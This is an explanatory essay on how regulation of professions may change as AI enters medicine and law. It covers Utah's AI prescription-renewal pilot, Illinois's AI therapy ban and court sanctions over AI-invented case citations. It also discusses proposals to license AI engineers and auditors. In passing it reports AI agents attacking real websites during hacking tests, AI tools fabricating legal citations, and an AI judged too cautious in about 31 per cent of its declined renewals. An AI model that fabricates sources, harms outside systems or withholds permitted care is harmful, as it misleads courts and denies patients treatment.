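The figures for bidding are surprising at first, since competition is supposed to get the public a good price. Guasch's explanation is that a company that negotiates directly with officials can get generous terms at the start, so it has less need to ask for more later. Bidders who expect a renegotiation can offer a price they don't intend to keep. The government may then choose the company best at renegotiating rather than the one best at supplying water.

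The difference between having a regulator and not having one is large, but the regulator may not explain all of it. Governments that set one up first may also have written better contracts, and water systems may be harder to run than power stations.

Companies did better than customers in these renegotiations. Prices rose in 62 per cent of them and fell in 19 per cent. In 69 per cent, companies got more time to make the investments they had promised, and in 18 per cent they had to invest sooner. Guasch accepts that some renegotiation is useful, because nobody can foresee everything that will happen over 30 years, but he thinks the rate was far too high for this to explain it. Chile later had an even higher rate. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2014), in *Renegotiations*, report that by 2006 the parties had renegotiated 47 of the 50 concessions that its public works ministry had awarded since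 1992.

Medical statutes have lasted much longer without formal revision, perhaps partly because they are vaguer. A contract that fixes the price of water is out of date as soon as costs change, but a law that requires doctors to behave properly can stay unchanged while doctors and courts change their minds about what that means.

### Who has the upper hand after signing

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how power shifts after a foreign company makes a deal to dig a mine in a poor country. Before the company invests, the government needs its money and skill, and the company can go elsewhere. Once the mine is open, the company can't move it, and the government has learned that the ore is there and something about how to run a mine. The government can then demand better terms, so Vernon called the original deal an "obsolescing bargain".

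Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and then earns $150 million a year. The company will build it only if it expects to keep at least $100 million a year, so the government can take at most $50 million. After the mine opens, the $1 billion has already been spent. If the company could earn only $20 million a year by closing the mine and selling the machinery, it will keep mining as long as it is left with slightly more than that. The government can now take almost $130 million. Chile's Congress went further in July 1971, when it voted unanimously to nationalise the country's large copper mines, which American companies had developed.

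Investors know about this risk and charge for it. Guasch cites estimates that the risk of government interference adds 2 to 6 percentage points to a company's cost of raising money. An extra 5 points can raise customers' prices by 20 per cent. A government would get a better deal at the start if it could promise not to abuse its position, but such promises are hard to make binding, as Mississippi's lottery company discovered.

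Oliver Hart and John Moore gave a more general explanation in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). In their model, a buyer and a seller sign a contract before they know what the product will be worth or what it will cost. Both learn these facts later but can't prove them in court, so the contract can't make the price depend on them. Either side can refuse to trade, so they change the price only when one of them would otherwise walk away from a trade that is still worth making, and only by enough to keep that party in.

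For example, a city agrees to pay a company $10 million for a year's supply of water, which is worth $20 million to the city. If supplying the water turns out to cost $13 million, the company would rather not do it, so the city has to raise the price to $13 million. If the cost is $9 million, the company may ask for more, but the city can ignore it, because the company would lose $1 million of profit by refusing to supply the water.

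Now suppose the company could have spent $2 million beforehand on equipment that cut its cost from $13 million to $9 million. The $4 million saving would have justified the expense. But the company breaks even without the equipment, and with it would earn only $1 million, less than the $2 million it spent. The other $3 million of the saving would go to the city, which would not have to raise the price. The prospect of renegotiation therefore deters the company from buying the equipment, even though the purchase would have left the company and the city together $2 million better off.

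In Guasch's data, companies started most renegotiations, although Vernon's theory suggests that governments would. A water company has sunk its investment in pipes, but the city can't go even a few days without water, the losing bidders are no longer competing, and the company knows far more about its own costs than the city does. Where customers had other suppliers, as in much of the electricity industry, companies had less power to insist on new terms and renegotiation was much rarer.

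A firm also keeps its leverage if it has more to offer later. A government can seize a copper mine and keep digging, but a seized factory may soon become obsolete if its products need to change every year. Later writers used this to explain why host governments had more success against mining companies than against manufacturers with advanced technology.

Doctors have some of the same advantages. A surgeon can't recover the ten years or more she spent training, but she can take her skill abroad, and the state would need another ten years to train a replacement. A threat to leave or stop work is weaker if the state can find doctors elsewhere. During the 1962 doctors' strike, Saskatchewan recruited doctors from Britain, which helped keep its hospitals and clinics open while the government and the striking doctors talked.

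## AI in medicine, law and other licensed work

Software that can diagnose an illness or draft a legal claim gives a state another way to do without the professionals who usually do this work. Susskind and Susskind predict that such software will eventually remove the reason for the grand bargain between society and the professions.

They argue that gatekeepers made sense when expertise existed only in books and in experts' heads. They think the system now works badly because most people can't afford a good professional and the best ones help only a few. They expect that for some years professionals will mostly use technology to do their usual work faster, while software takes over a growing number of tasks, and that in the long run software will do most of the work. In medicine, for example, a nurse with a good diagnostic system might first do part of the family doctor's job, and patients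 might later do some of it themselves.

### Judgement, responsibility and trust

Professionals often say that their work requires judgement, which a machine can't have. The Susskinds call this the "AI fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a machine can match an expert only by reasoning as the expert does. They made the same mistake in the 1980s, when they helped to build a program that advised on a British statute about time limits for legal claims. They built it by asking the leading expert how he reasoned, and they assumed that nobody could build a world-class chess program, because a champion can't fully explain his moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching up to 330 million moves a second, without imitating him. The Susskinds think people ask for a professional's judgement because they are uncertain, and that machines can often deal with uncertainty better.

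This argument is persuasive when someone can check the answer later. A chess game has a winner, and a biopsy shows whether a mole was cancerous. But a man whose blood pressure tablets make him tired has to weigh feeling well now against a lower risk of a stroke in ten years, and he can't learn from data about other patients which he should care about more. A machine might explain the choice better than a rushed doctor would, but it would also have to detect that the tablets were causing the tiredness. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News, in *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, that when a patient who wants a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it.

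A more durable argument for reserving the work to professionals is that somebody must answer for it. A client can sue a careless solicitor and a tribunal can end his career, whereas software has no career to lose. But the company behind the software can pay damages, and a regulator can take the product off the market. Accountability therefore requires a person or firm to bear the consequences when the work goes wrong, but it doesn't require a professional to do the work.

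Trust is a similar problem. Eriksen and Andreassen (2025), in *Symposium*, summarise work by Eva Krick, who argues that outsiders can't easily judge an expert's competence or integrity, so they rely on signs such as certificates and past results. Software could do very well on past results, as the Stanford skin-cancer system did. Integrity is harder to test, because a patient can't see whether the maker of a prescribing tool takes money from a drug company. Eriksen and Andreassen would rather renew the professions' contract with society than abandon it, though they admit that self-regulation has not been enough.

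Bell and Rogers (2025), in *Becoming, Doing, Being*, raise a problem that the Susskinds largely overlook. Lawyers accept years of training and the threat of discipline partly because the profession offers them status and interesting work. If AI makes those rewards less certain, fewer people may be willing to practise law, and there may be too few lawyers to take responsibility for what AI produces. There is little research on lawyers and generative AI, so this is still only a reasonable guess.

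A state has roughly five choices when software begins to do licensed work. It can forbid the software, require a licensed person to sign for its work, allow it for a trial period, license the firm that offers it, or license the software itself.

### Illinois bans AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect immediately. It bans anyone in the state from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and billing, and to transcribe sessions if the client consents in writing, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions. The state's licensing department can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members provide much of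 the therapy, supported the law.

Illinois's ban on AI therapy does not depend on how well a product works. In a randomised trial published by Dartmouth College researchers in 2025, people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot improved considerably more than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and the trial lasted only weeks, so it doesn't show that such a chatbot is safe to sell. But Illinois has no procedure for approving a chatbot that has been tested more thoroughly.

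The law also misses much of what it was meant to stop, because it covers only services that claim to offer therapy. People can still discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot. The makers of Ash, an app designed for mental health, withdrew it from Illinois and complained that general-purpose chatbots were still available there. A company might also challenge the ban as a restriction on speech, though the ban, unlike Colorado's law, doesn't favour one point of view.

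Illinois keeps all four premises of the argument for professional autonomy. The most doubtful is that the exchange is fair to both sides, because therapists keep their exclusive right to practice while someone who can't find or afford a therapist may turn to a chatbot that wasn't designed for therapy.

### Lawyers who sign for a machine's work

Courts have mostly let lawyers use AI and held them responsible for the results. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by the brief when challenged. The following year the American Bar Association advised that lawyers' existing duties cover AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect clients' secrets when using it and check its output, and they can't bill clients for hours that the software saved.

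In June 2025 Victoria Sharp, one of England's most senior judges, dealt with a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI and his solicitor had relied on it, although clients normally rely on their solicitors for research. Sharp referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers who mislead a court in this way could face contempt proceedings.

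An Australian lawyer suffered more lasting consequences after he gave a family court a list of invented cases. Bell and Rogers note that the regulator in Victoria barred him from running his own practice or handling clients' money, and required him to work under supervision for two years.

Lawyers also need to check the output of specialist tools. Bell and Rogers cite a 2024 study in which Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products that search a database of real law before they answer. All of them still sometimes invented material, and the researchers concluded that lawyers could not responsibly rely on any of them unchecked. Newer products are probably better, but lawyers may check them less carefully as a result.

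A signature is most useful when the signer can find errors in a reasonable amount of time. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists. It takes much longer to notice that the software has left out the best argument, and a lawyer who approves fifty documents a day will probably miss the omission. The lawyer's time also limits how cheap the service can become. If software drafts a contract in a minute and a lawyer needs half an hour to check it, the client still pays for the half hour.

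This option therefore keeps the bargain nearly intact, but it relies more on the premise that practitioners can judge one another's work. They now also have to judge the work of a machine, which shows no visible signs of fatigue or uncertainty.

### Utah's prescription trial

Utah went further in 2024, when its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to suspend particular state rules while a company tests a product. Doctronic, a New York company that already offered a free health chatbot and $39 video appointments with doctors, applied for permission to let its AI renew prescriptions.

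Doctronic argued that all but five of Utah's counties had areas short of primary care doctors, and that doctors often renew prescriptions for long-term conditions without clinical contact. It also cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

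The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, allows Doctronic's software to renew some prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software compares the prescription with a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. It may then renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass difficult cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for one at any time.

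Doctors' oversight decreases in stages. For the first 250 patients, they check every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

In return, Utah's licensing division agreed not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI had authorised, which they may never have seen. Patients can still sue Doctronic for compensation if they are injured, and the company has malpractice insurance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

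The permission lasted 12 months and could be extended once by up to 12 more. Either side could end it at any time for any reason, so Doctronic had much less security than an ordinary licence holder. Utah could suspend only its own rules. As the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, signalled that it would not intervene.

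### What the doctors said

Utah announced the trial in January 2026. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, warned of serious risks to patients if AI worked without a doctor's input. The state's medical board complained that it learned of the agreement only after the service was running. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share results with the board, but nobody had asked the board whether the trial should take place.

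At a meeting in March, board members told the office's director, Zach Boyd, that the trial amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). They worried about liability and particular drugs on the list. Boyd said individual doctors couldn't opt out, because the choice belonged to the patient. The board's chairman, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", and the history of the General Medical Council suggests that his fear was reasonable.

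On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose or have spent years on a drug that no longer suits him. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that doctors were still approving every renewal, that practising specialists had reviewed the plan before it began, and that the board's role was advisory. It also suggested that the board should have agreed its letter at a public meeting.

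The board described how doctors should renew prescriptions, while Doctronic described how they often do. Both could be right, and the software should probably have to outperform doctors' actual practice rather than the ideal. All 11 signatories were doctors or physician assistants, so they had a professional interest in the answer, but that doesn't make them wrong about the drugs. The list included apixaban, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on the patient's kidney function. The state later removed two drugs from the list but continued the trial. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records.

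### What the trial has found

Results from the pilot's first five months appeared in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the AI did not recommend renewal, doctors agreed in 69 per cent of cases and thought it too cautious in the other 31 per cent, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

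For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. A doctor can stop all 65 in the first phase, but in the last phase these renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, and a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent would include between three and seven of them. The AI would also not recommend renewal for about 87 patients whose doctors would have renewed the drug.

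Most of those 65 disagreements might be harmless. About three months into the trial, the office reported in an online update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had so far rated none of the disagreements worse than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm.

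The sample is small, and the doctors who reviewed the cases work with Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review. The 91 per cent figure is hard to judge without knowing how often two doctors, working separately, agree about the same renewal. It would be worrying if they agreed 99 per cent of the time, but rather good if they agreed 85 per cent of the time.

The trial has also moved slowly. Its 12-month first term began when the parties signed, before any patient had used the service, and Origo reported in October 2026 that doctors still had to approve every prescription renewal. Becker's Hospital Review described a stricter test than the one in the agreement, with doctors checking the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which might explain the delay. The office had left most measurements of benefit to the later phases, so the first term was ending with some evidence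 about safety and very little about whether patients were better off.

Utah has given up the premise that practitioners should regulate the work. Individual doctors still check the prescription renewals, but commerce department officials decide whether the software is good enough, with advice from the profession's board. Utah is also testing the premise that officials can't protect patients well, since monthly error rates give its officials more information than most medical boards have.

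### Acne cream and a seat for the board

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more trials, this time with outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises, mostly for women with problems after childbirth. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists the telehealth, pharmacy and medical practice rules that the state agreed not to enforce.

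The third company, Nolla Health, is allowed to let its AI write a patient's first prescription for acne, while Doctronic's AI is not allowed to write first prescriptions. The patient scans her face with a phone, and the software chooses among eight creams and gels. A doctor checks prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. That is fewer than in Doctronic's trial, but the likely side effects are redness and peeling skin. The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

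Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its trial, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state had imposed the earlier Doctronic trial on the profession, and the board seems to have gained a role in Nolla's trial because it protested. The board still has no veto, so the state has made a concession but has not fully renegotiated its social contract with the profession.

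### A law firm licence for Garfield

In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had used an existing type of licence to authorise Garfield.Law, which it called the first law firm to provide its services through AI. The firm's software helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. An ordinary solicitor would often cost more than the debt, while Garfield.Law charges £2 to send the debtor a polite reminder.

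The Solicitors Regulation Authority asked how the firm would check its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The software may not suggest case law because the risk of invented cases was too high. It also needs the client's approval before each step. Young planned to check every document at first and only samples later, much as Utah's trials do. Named solicitors are accountable for whatever the system produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as any other firm.

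The arrangement suits debt claims because they are fairly uniform and the sums are small. A mistake in a letter about a £600 invoice is annoying but usually correctable. The debtor is less protected than the client, since he didn't choose the firm and its letter may frighten him into paying a bad claim. Very cheap letters could produce many more bad claims, though they also help small suppliers whose customers ignore invoices.

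By authorising Garfield, the regulator gave up part of the premise that officials can't protect clients well. It approved a process, including what the software must not do, where it would once have relied mainly on a solicitor's training. But it kept solicitors involved and needed no new statute. The 2007 reform had already separated the regulator from the profession's lobbying body, which probably made it easier to admit a competitor that other solicitors might not welcome.

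### Licensing the software

In January 2025 David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The system would need FDA authorisation as a medical device and permission under state law. The House sent the bill to a committee, as it had earlier versions. Later that year Eric Bressman and colleagues asked in *JAMA Internal Medicine* whether it was time to license AI as a medical practitioner, with supervised practice and continued oversight like a human clinician's.

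Doctronic's AI, like a new doctor, is supposed to start under close supervision and earn more freedom. The comparison is limited, because a medical board that suspends a careless doctor removes one doctor, while the same fault in an AI system can affect every patient who uses it. Correcting the system can also protect all of those patients at once, which a disciplinary tribunal cannot do.

A doctor's licence also assumes that she remains the same person as she learns. Doctronic's proposal included regular updates and the use of clinical results in training, but it didn't require doctors to repeat the first 250 checks after a major change. The system that reaches the last phase might differ a good deal from the one that passed the first. A state that licensed the software would have to decide which changes need a new test. Requiring one for every update might leave patients with an outdated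 version, but without any retesting, the original test would soon be poor evidence about the version in use.

Under this option, most of the argument for professional autonomy would no longer apply, because outsiders could measure how well the system works, as with the free skin tool. The arrangement would be closer to drug regulation than to a professional bargain.

The company that owned the system would then control access to the expertise. The Susskinds regard this as a serious danger because large technology companies could replace the professions as gatekeepers. A profession has thousands of members, so a patient who distrusts one doctor can usually find another. If most prescriptions came from two or three companies' systems, she would have less choice, and the engineers who built those systems would owe her none of the personal duties a doctor owes her.

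## Whether AI developers could form a profession

Engineers who build AI systems might owe the public more if they belonged to a profession of their own. Established professions usually have settled knowledge, controlled entry, an identifiable client, a duty that can override an employer's instructions, and a body that can expel members. AI engineers lack most of these, but American doctors in 1850 lacked several too.

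### The five marks

People disagree about whether AI engineers have settled knowledge. Universities teach much the same mathematics and methods, and engineers who change companies don't have to start again. But engineers have no agreed way to tell whether a system is safe. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), AI companies and their outside evaluators agree that the science of testing can't yet ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results often reveal little about what a model will do in other settings.

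A profession can start before its knowledge is settled. When Illinois made unlicensed medical practice illegal in 1877, many American doctors still doubted that germs caused disease. Midwife licensing seems to have saved lives even where the training was very basic. Knowing how to prevent some serious harms may be enough for AI engineers to form a profession.

AI development has no controlled entry. The leading companies reject most applicants, but those applicants may lawfully build AI elsewhere, with or without a degree.

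People disagree about who an AI developer's client is. An engineer works for a company that sells other businesses access to its models, and those businesses' customers may not know which model they are using. Auditors cope with a similar arrangement, since the company they audit pays them while they owe their main duty to investors. But investors all want accurate accounts, whereas people use a general-purpose model for everything from poems to diagnoses, so its engineers can't easily say whose interests they should put first.

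AI developers mostly lack a professional duty that can override their obligations to an employer. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics that puts the public good first, but no law requires engineers to join or employers to respect the code. A 2025 California law protects whistleblowers who report serious AI risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The law does less for engineers who simply refuse to do the work.

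CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. No professional body existed that could judge whether their conduct was proper.

AI developers have no professional body that can stop them from working by expelling them. The Association for Computing Machinery can expel an engineer, but she would lose little more than membership benefits such as a magazine subscription, and she could keep working.

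### A licence for AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes that the law should allow only licensed engineers to build commercial AI products. Applicants would have to show competence and hold a suitable degree that included courses in safety and ethics, which few AI degrees now require. Academic researchers and open-source volunteers would not need a licence, just as scientists who study new treatments in a laboratory do not need a licence to practise medicine.

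States usually handle licensing, but Sharma prefers a federal board because AI products cross state lines so easily. The board would have lay members, and she suggests it could have as many people who don't practise AI engineering as people who do. It would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. The board and the professional associations would then write detailed technical and ethical standards, and tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public. A tribunal could fine engineers, order more training, or suspend or revoke their licences.

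Malpractice suits are the other means of enforcement. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that a whole industry is careless. In 1932, for example, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs had them at the time. In a malpractice case, the jury must generally accept the profession's own standard, which expert witnesses explain. An engineer who followed a minority view would not be liable if responsible experts supported it.

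Sharma thinks courts will apply this standard to AI engineers only if the law licenses them and makes their standards mandatory. People harmed by a product could then sue its engineers without ever having dealt with them, and no contract could remove that right. She expects employers to pay for the insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

Judging malpractice by common practice protects engineers as well as the public. If every company skips a certain test, skipping it is not malpractice, so a complacent profession could excuse its own carelessness. Lay members might object, but only if they knew the test existed.

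Sharma would license engineers because they choose the data and methods that make a system harmful, and inspectors may be unable to find or undo the damage afterwards. She cites a review of 731 AI tools for diagnosing covid-19 or predicting its course, of which only five performed adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. However, university researchers built many such tools, and they would not need a licence under her proposal until someone used the tools commercially.

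She also distrusts the alternatives, because regulators can't match the industry's salaries and therefore lack expertise, and licences for companies or models might entrench the largest firms. An engineer could take a personal licence to a competitor, or use it to reassure investors in her own company. This is plausible for a firm that makes medical software, but much less so at the frontier, where a new company also needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power.

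### An engineer who refuses to sign

Suppose the profession has adopted a standard for software that advises patients about their medicines. Before release, a licensed engineer must test the software on 1,000 realistic questions, and it may give dangerous answers to no more than 5. She finds 12 dangerous answers, but her manager wants to release the software on Friday anyway because a competitor's product comes out the following week.

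Without a licensing law, an AI developer who objects to a job can argue, resign or talk to a journalist, and her manager can give the job to someone else. California's whistleblower law would probably not help her. It mainly covers catastrophic risks, which the state defines as single events that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation.

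Under Sharma's proposal, the engineer can refuse and point to the standard, and any colleague who replaces her must follow it too. This gives legal force to the kind of shared code Michael Davis described. If a colleague signs and a patient is poisoned, the patient's lawyer can ask for the test results. An expert can then testify that the result of 12 exceeded the limit of 5, and the colleague may lose both the lawsuit and his licence.

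The engineer who refused might still lose her job. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company who had opposed testing a diarrhoea medicine for children because she thought it contained too much saccharin. The court accepted that an employer could be liable for dismissing a professional who had obeyed a clear rule of her profession, but Pierce had relied on the Hippocratic Oath, which it found too general. A written limit of 5 in 1,000 would help an AI engineer much more than an oath to do no harm, which would probably also be too general.

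The standard may also be too strict. Some patients can't reach a pharmacist, and for them software that makes 12 dangerous mistakes in 1,000 answers might be safer than guessing. Sharma expects engineers who face malpractice suits to stay well below the limit. That caution protects patients from bad software, but patients who would have benefited from an earlier release can't sue over the delay.

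### No agreed standard of care

The limit of 5 in 1,000 is invented, and critics doubt that AI engineers could agree on a real one. The law professor Bryan Choi, who has considered whether courts should treat software developers as professionals, is sceptical about extending this to AI engineers because their field is young. Sharma replies that the field's youth is a reason to organise it. Medicine has standards even though doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work.

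Sharma's reply works best for simple precautions. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI agents attacked real businesses and government websites in 2026 while companies were testing the agents' ability to hack. A rule that engineers must isolate such tests from the internet, and check that the isolation works, doesn't require a complete science of AI safety. Oddly, she lets the board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering.

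More ambitious standards would be harder to write in time. Sharma admires the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, but thousands of experts took six years to prepare it, and ChatGPT has existed for only four.

### The exam that 81 people took

American software engineers have already tried to form a licensed profession. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license them. The following year the ACM opposed licensing because it judged the field's knowledge too immature for a licence to assure the public that software was safe. Other engineering bodies disagreed, and in 2013 the council that writes licensing exams for the states offered a professional exam in software engineering. By 2018, after five sittings, 81 people had taken it. The council last offered it in April 2019, when the country had more than a million software developers.

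The route to the exam was part of the problem. Candidates normally needed an engineering degree, about four years' experience and a pass in an earlier exam on engineering fundamentals. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson pointed out that this earlier exam covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers study.

The larger problem was that hardly anyone needed the licence. Most states let a company's employees do engineering work on its products without one, and customers didn't ask for it. Sharma's licence would be compulsory, so engineers could not ignore it as they ignored this one. The low number of candidates, 81, is weak evidence that a compulsory licence would fail, though it suggests that engineers won't create a profession by themselves. Larson's theory of closure predicts that more software engineers would have wanted the licence, but perhaps they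 were paid well enough without it.

In *Licensing AI Engineers*, Schneier (2024) responded to a draft of Sharma's article by saying that he could see the appeal of the idea but that it had never seemed feasible. A reader added that licensing suits slow-moving fields, because examiners in fast-moving ones end up testing skills that practitioners no longer use.

### Large teams, foreign engineers and powerful employers

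Hundreds of people may work on a frontier model, and each can blame the others when it causes harm. Sharma wants whoever gives an AI product its final approval to be responsible for all of it, and bases this on a precedent from engineering. In 1981, walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer who had approved an unsafe change to the design later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for the whole design.

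A structural engineer can recalculate the load on a walkway, but nobody can read all the text that a frontier model learned from. Anyone who signed off on a model would therefore have to rely on other people's checks. The partner in charge of auditing a multinational company already does this, so large teams don't rule out personal responsibility. However, a company might give the authority to sign to someone junior and expendable, and the licensing board would need a rule against that.

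Engineers can also move abroad, and anyone can download a model made in another country. A licensing law could still require a licensed engineer's approval for every AI product sold in the United States, wherever its makers live, much as foreign drugs need American approval. This would apply to foreign companies that want American customers, but it would do little about models that their makers give away, especially as Sharma exempts open-source contributors.

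Employers have a good deal of power over engineers, who may hold shares in the company and have few other places to do the same work. But skilled engineers are scarce, so a company that dismissed one for following the rules might have trouble replacing her. A licence would give her more power because the company would need her to sign off on the work as well as do it.

Engineers' power to refuse may shrink as AI systems do more of the engineering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, noted that developers were trying hard to automate large parts of AI research. If software writes the training code and chooses the data, engineers have fewer decisions they could refuse to make. The law could still require an engineer's signature, but she would be like a lawyer approving a machine's drafts, and would understand less and less of what she was signing.

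### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would put the duty on the company. They argue mainly against regulating models. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below this threshold but wrote code better than many larger ones. Developers had found that they could improve a model by giving it more time to work on each answer, and a training threshold doesn't include that computation.

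Companies change more slowly than models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. As an illustration, they suggest a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a law could address everything that makes a firm risky, including poor security, disloyal staff and models used only internally. They compare this to banking, where a careless firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

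Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Ball has since advised the White House and then joined OpenAI. His career doesn't affect the merits of the argument, which is a good one for deciding whom to regulate. Its weakness is that a firm that copied a dangerous technique for only $200 million would escape the law.

A duty that falls only on a firm can be weaker than one that also falls on its engineers. Suppose that releasing the medicines software on Friday would earn the company an extra $50 million, and that the company sees a 10 per cent chance of a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $10 million, so a company that cares only about money will release it. The engineer gains little from a Friday release and could lose her licence and her career, so she has good reason to refuse, unless she owns a lot of the company's shares. A fine also falls on shareholders,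 while the people who made the decision can take the same habits to their next employer unless a tribunal revokes their licences.

An engineer's licence has the opposite weakness, because no engineer decides the security budget or how the company treats internal complaints. Lawmakers can combine the two. Since 2016, British regulators have supervised each bank as a firm and have also had to approve its senior managers, who are personally answerable for particular parts of the business. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. A similar rule for AI companies would cover the manager who ordered the Friday release, without requiring a definition of AI engineering.

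### The auditors of AI

A profession might also form among the people who check AI companies. In September 2026 California enacted AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit, meaning one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor registers by paying a fee and describing its services, qualifications and methods. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

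California's registration of auditors is in effect a licence, which the state can revoke if an auditor breaks the rules. It is a weak licence because nobody has to pass a test. Auditors must make sure that their staff are competent, but the state doesn't check this before they start work.

The act, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets fairly detailed rules on auditors' independence. Auditors may not review their own work or have an interest in the company that would impair their judgement, although an ordinary fee doesn't count as such an interest. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company, had a material role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it.

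Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have thus secured an easy way into the new profession of AI auditing. AI auditors wanted the law too. The head of BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, testified in favour of an early version of the bill and also represented an auditors' association at the hearing. Larson would expect a profession to begin this way, though that doesn't make the law a bad idea.

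AI auditors will therefore have a form of controlled entry and a public body that can expel them, neither of which AI engineers have. Their knowledge is no more settled than the engineers', since both depend on the same immature tests. It also has to be very broad, so the auditors may turn out to be several professions. Jefferson Public Radio cites guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, who think a proper evaluation can require experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety.

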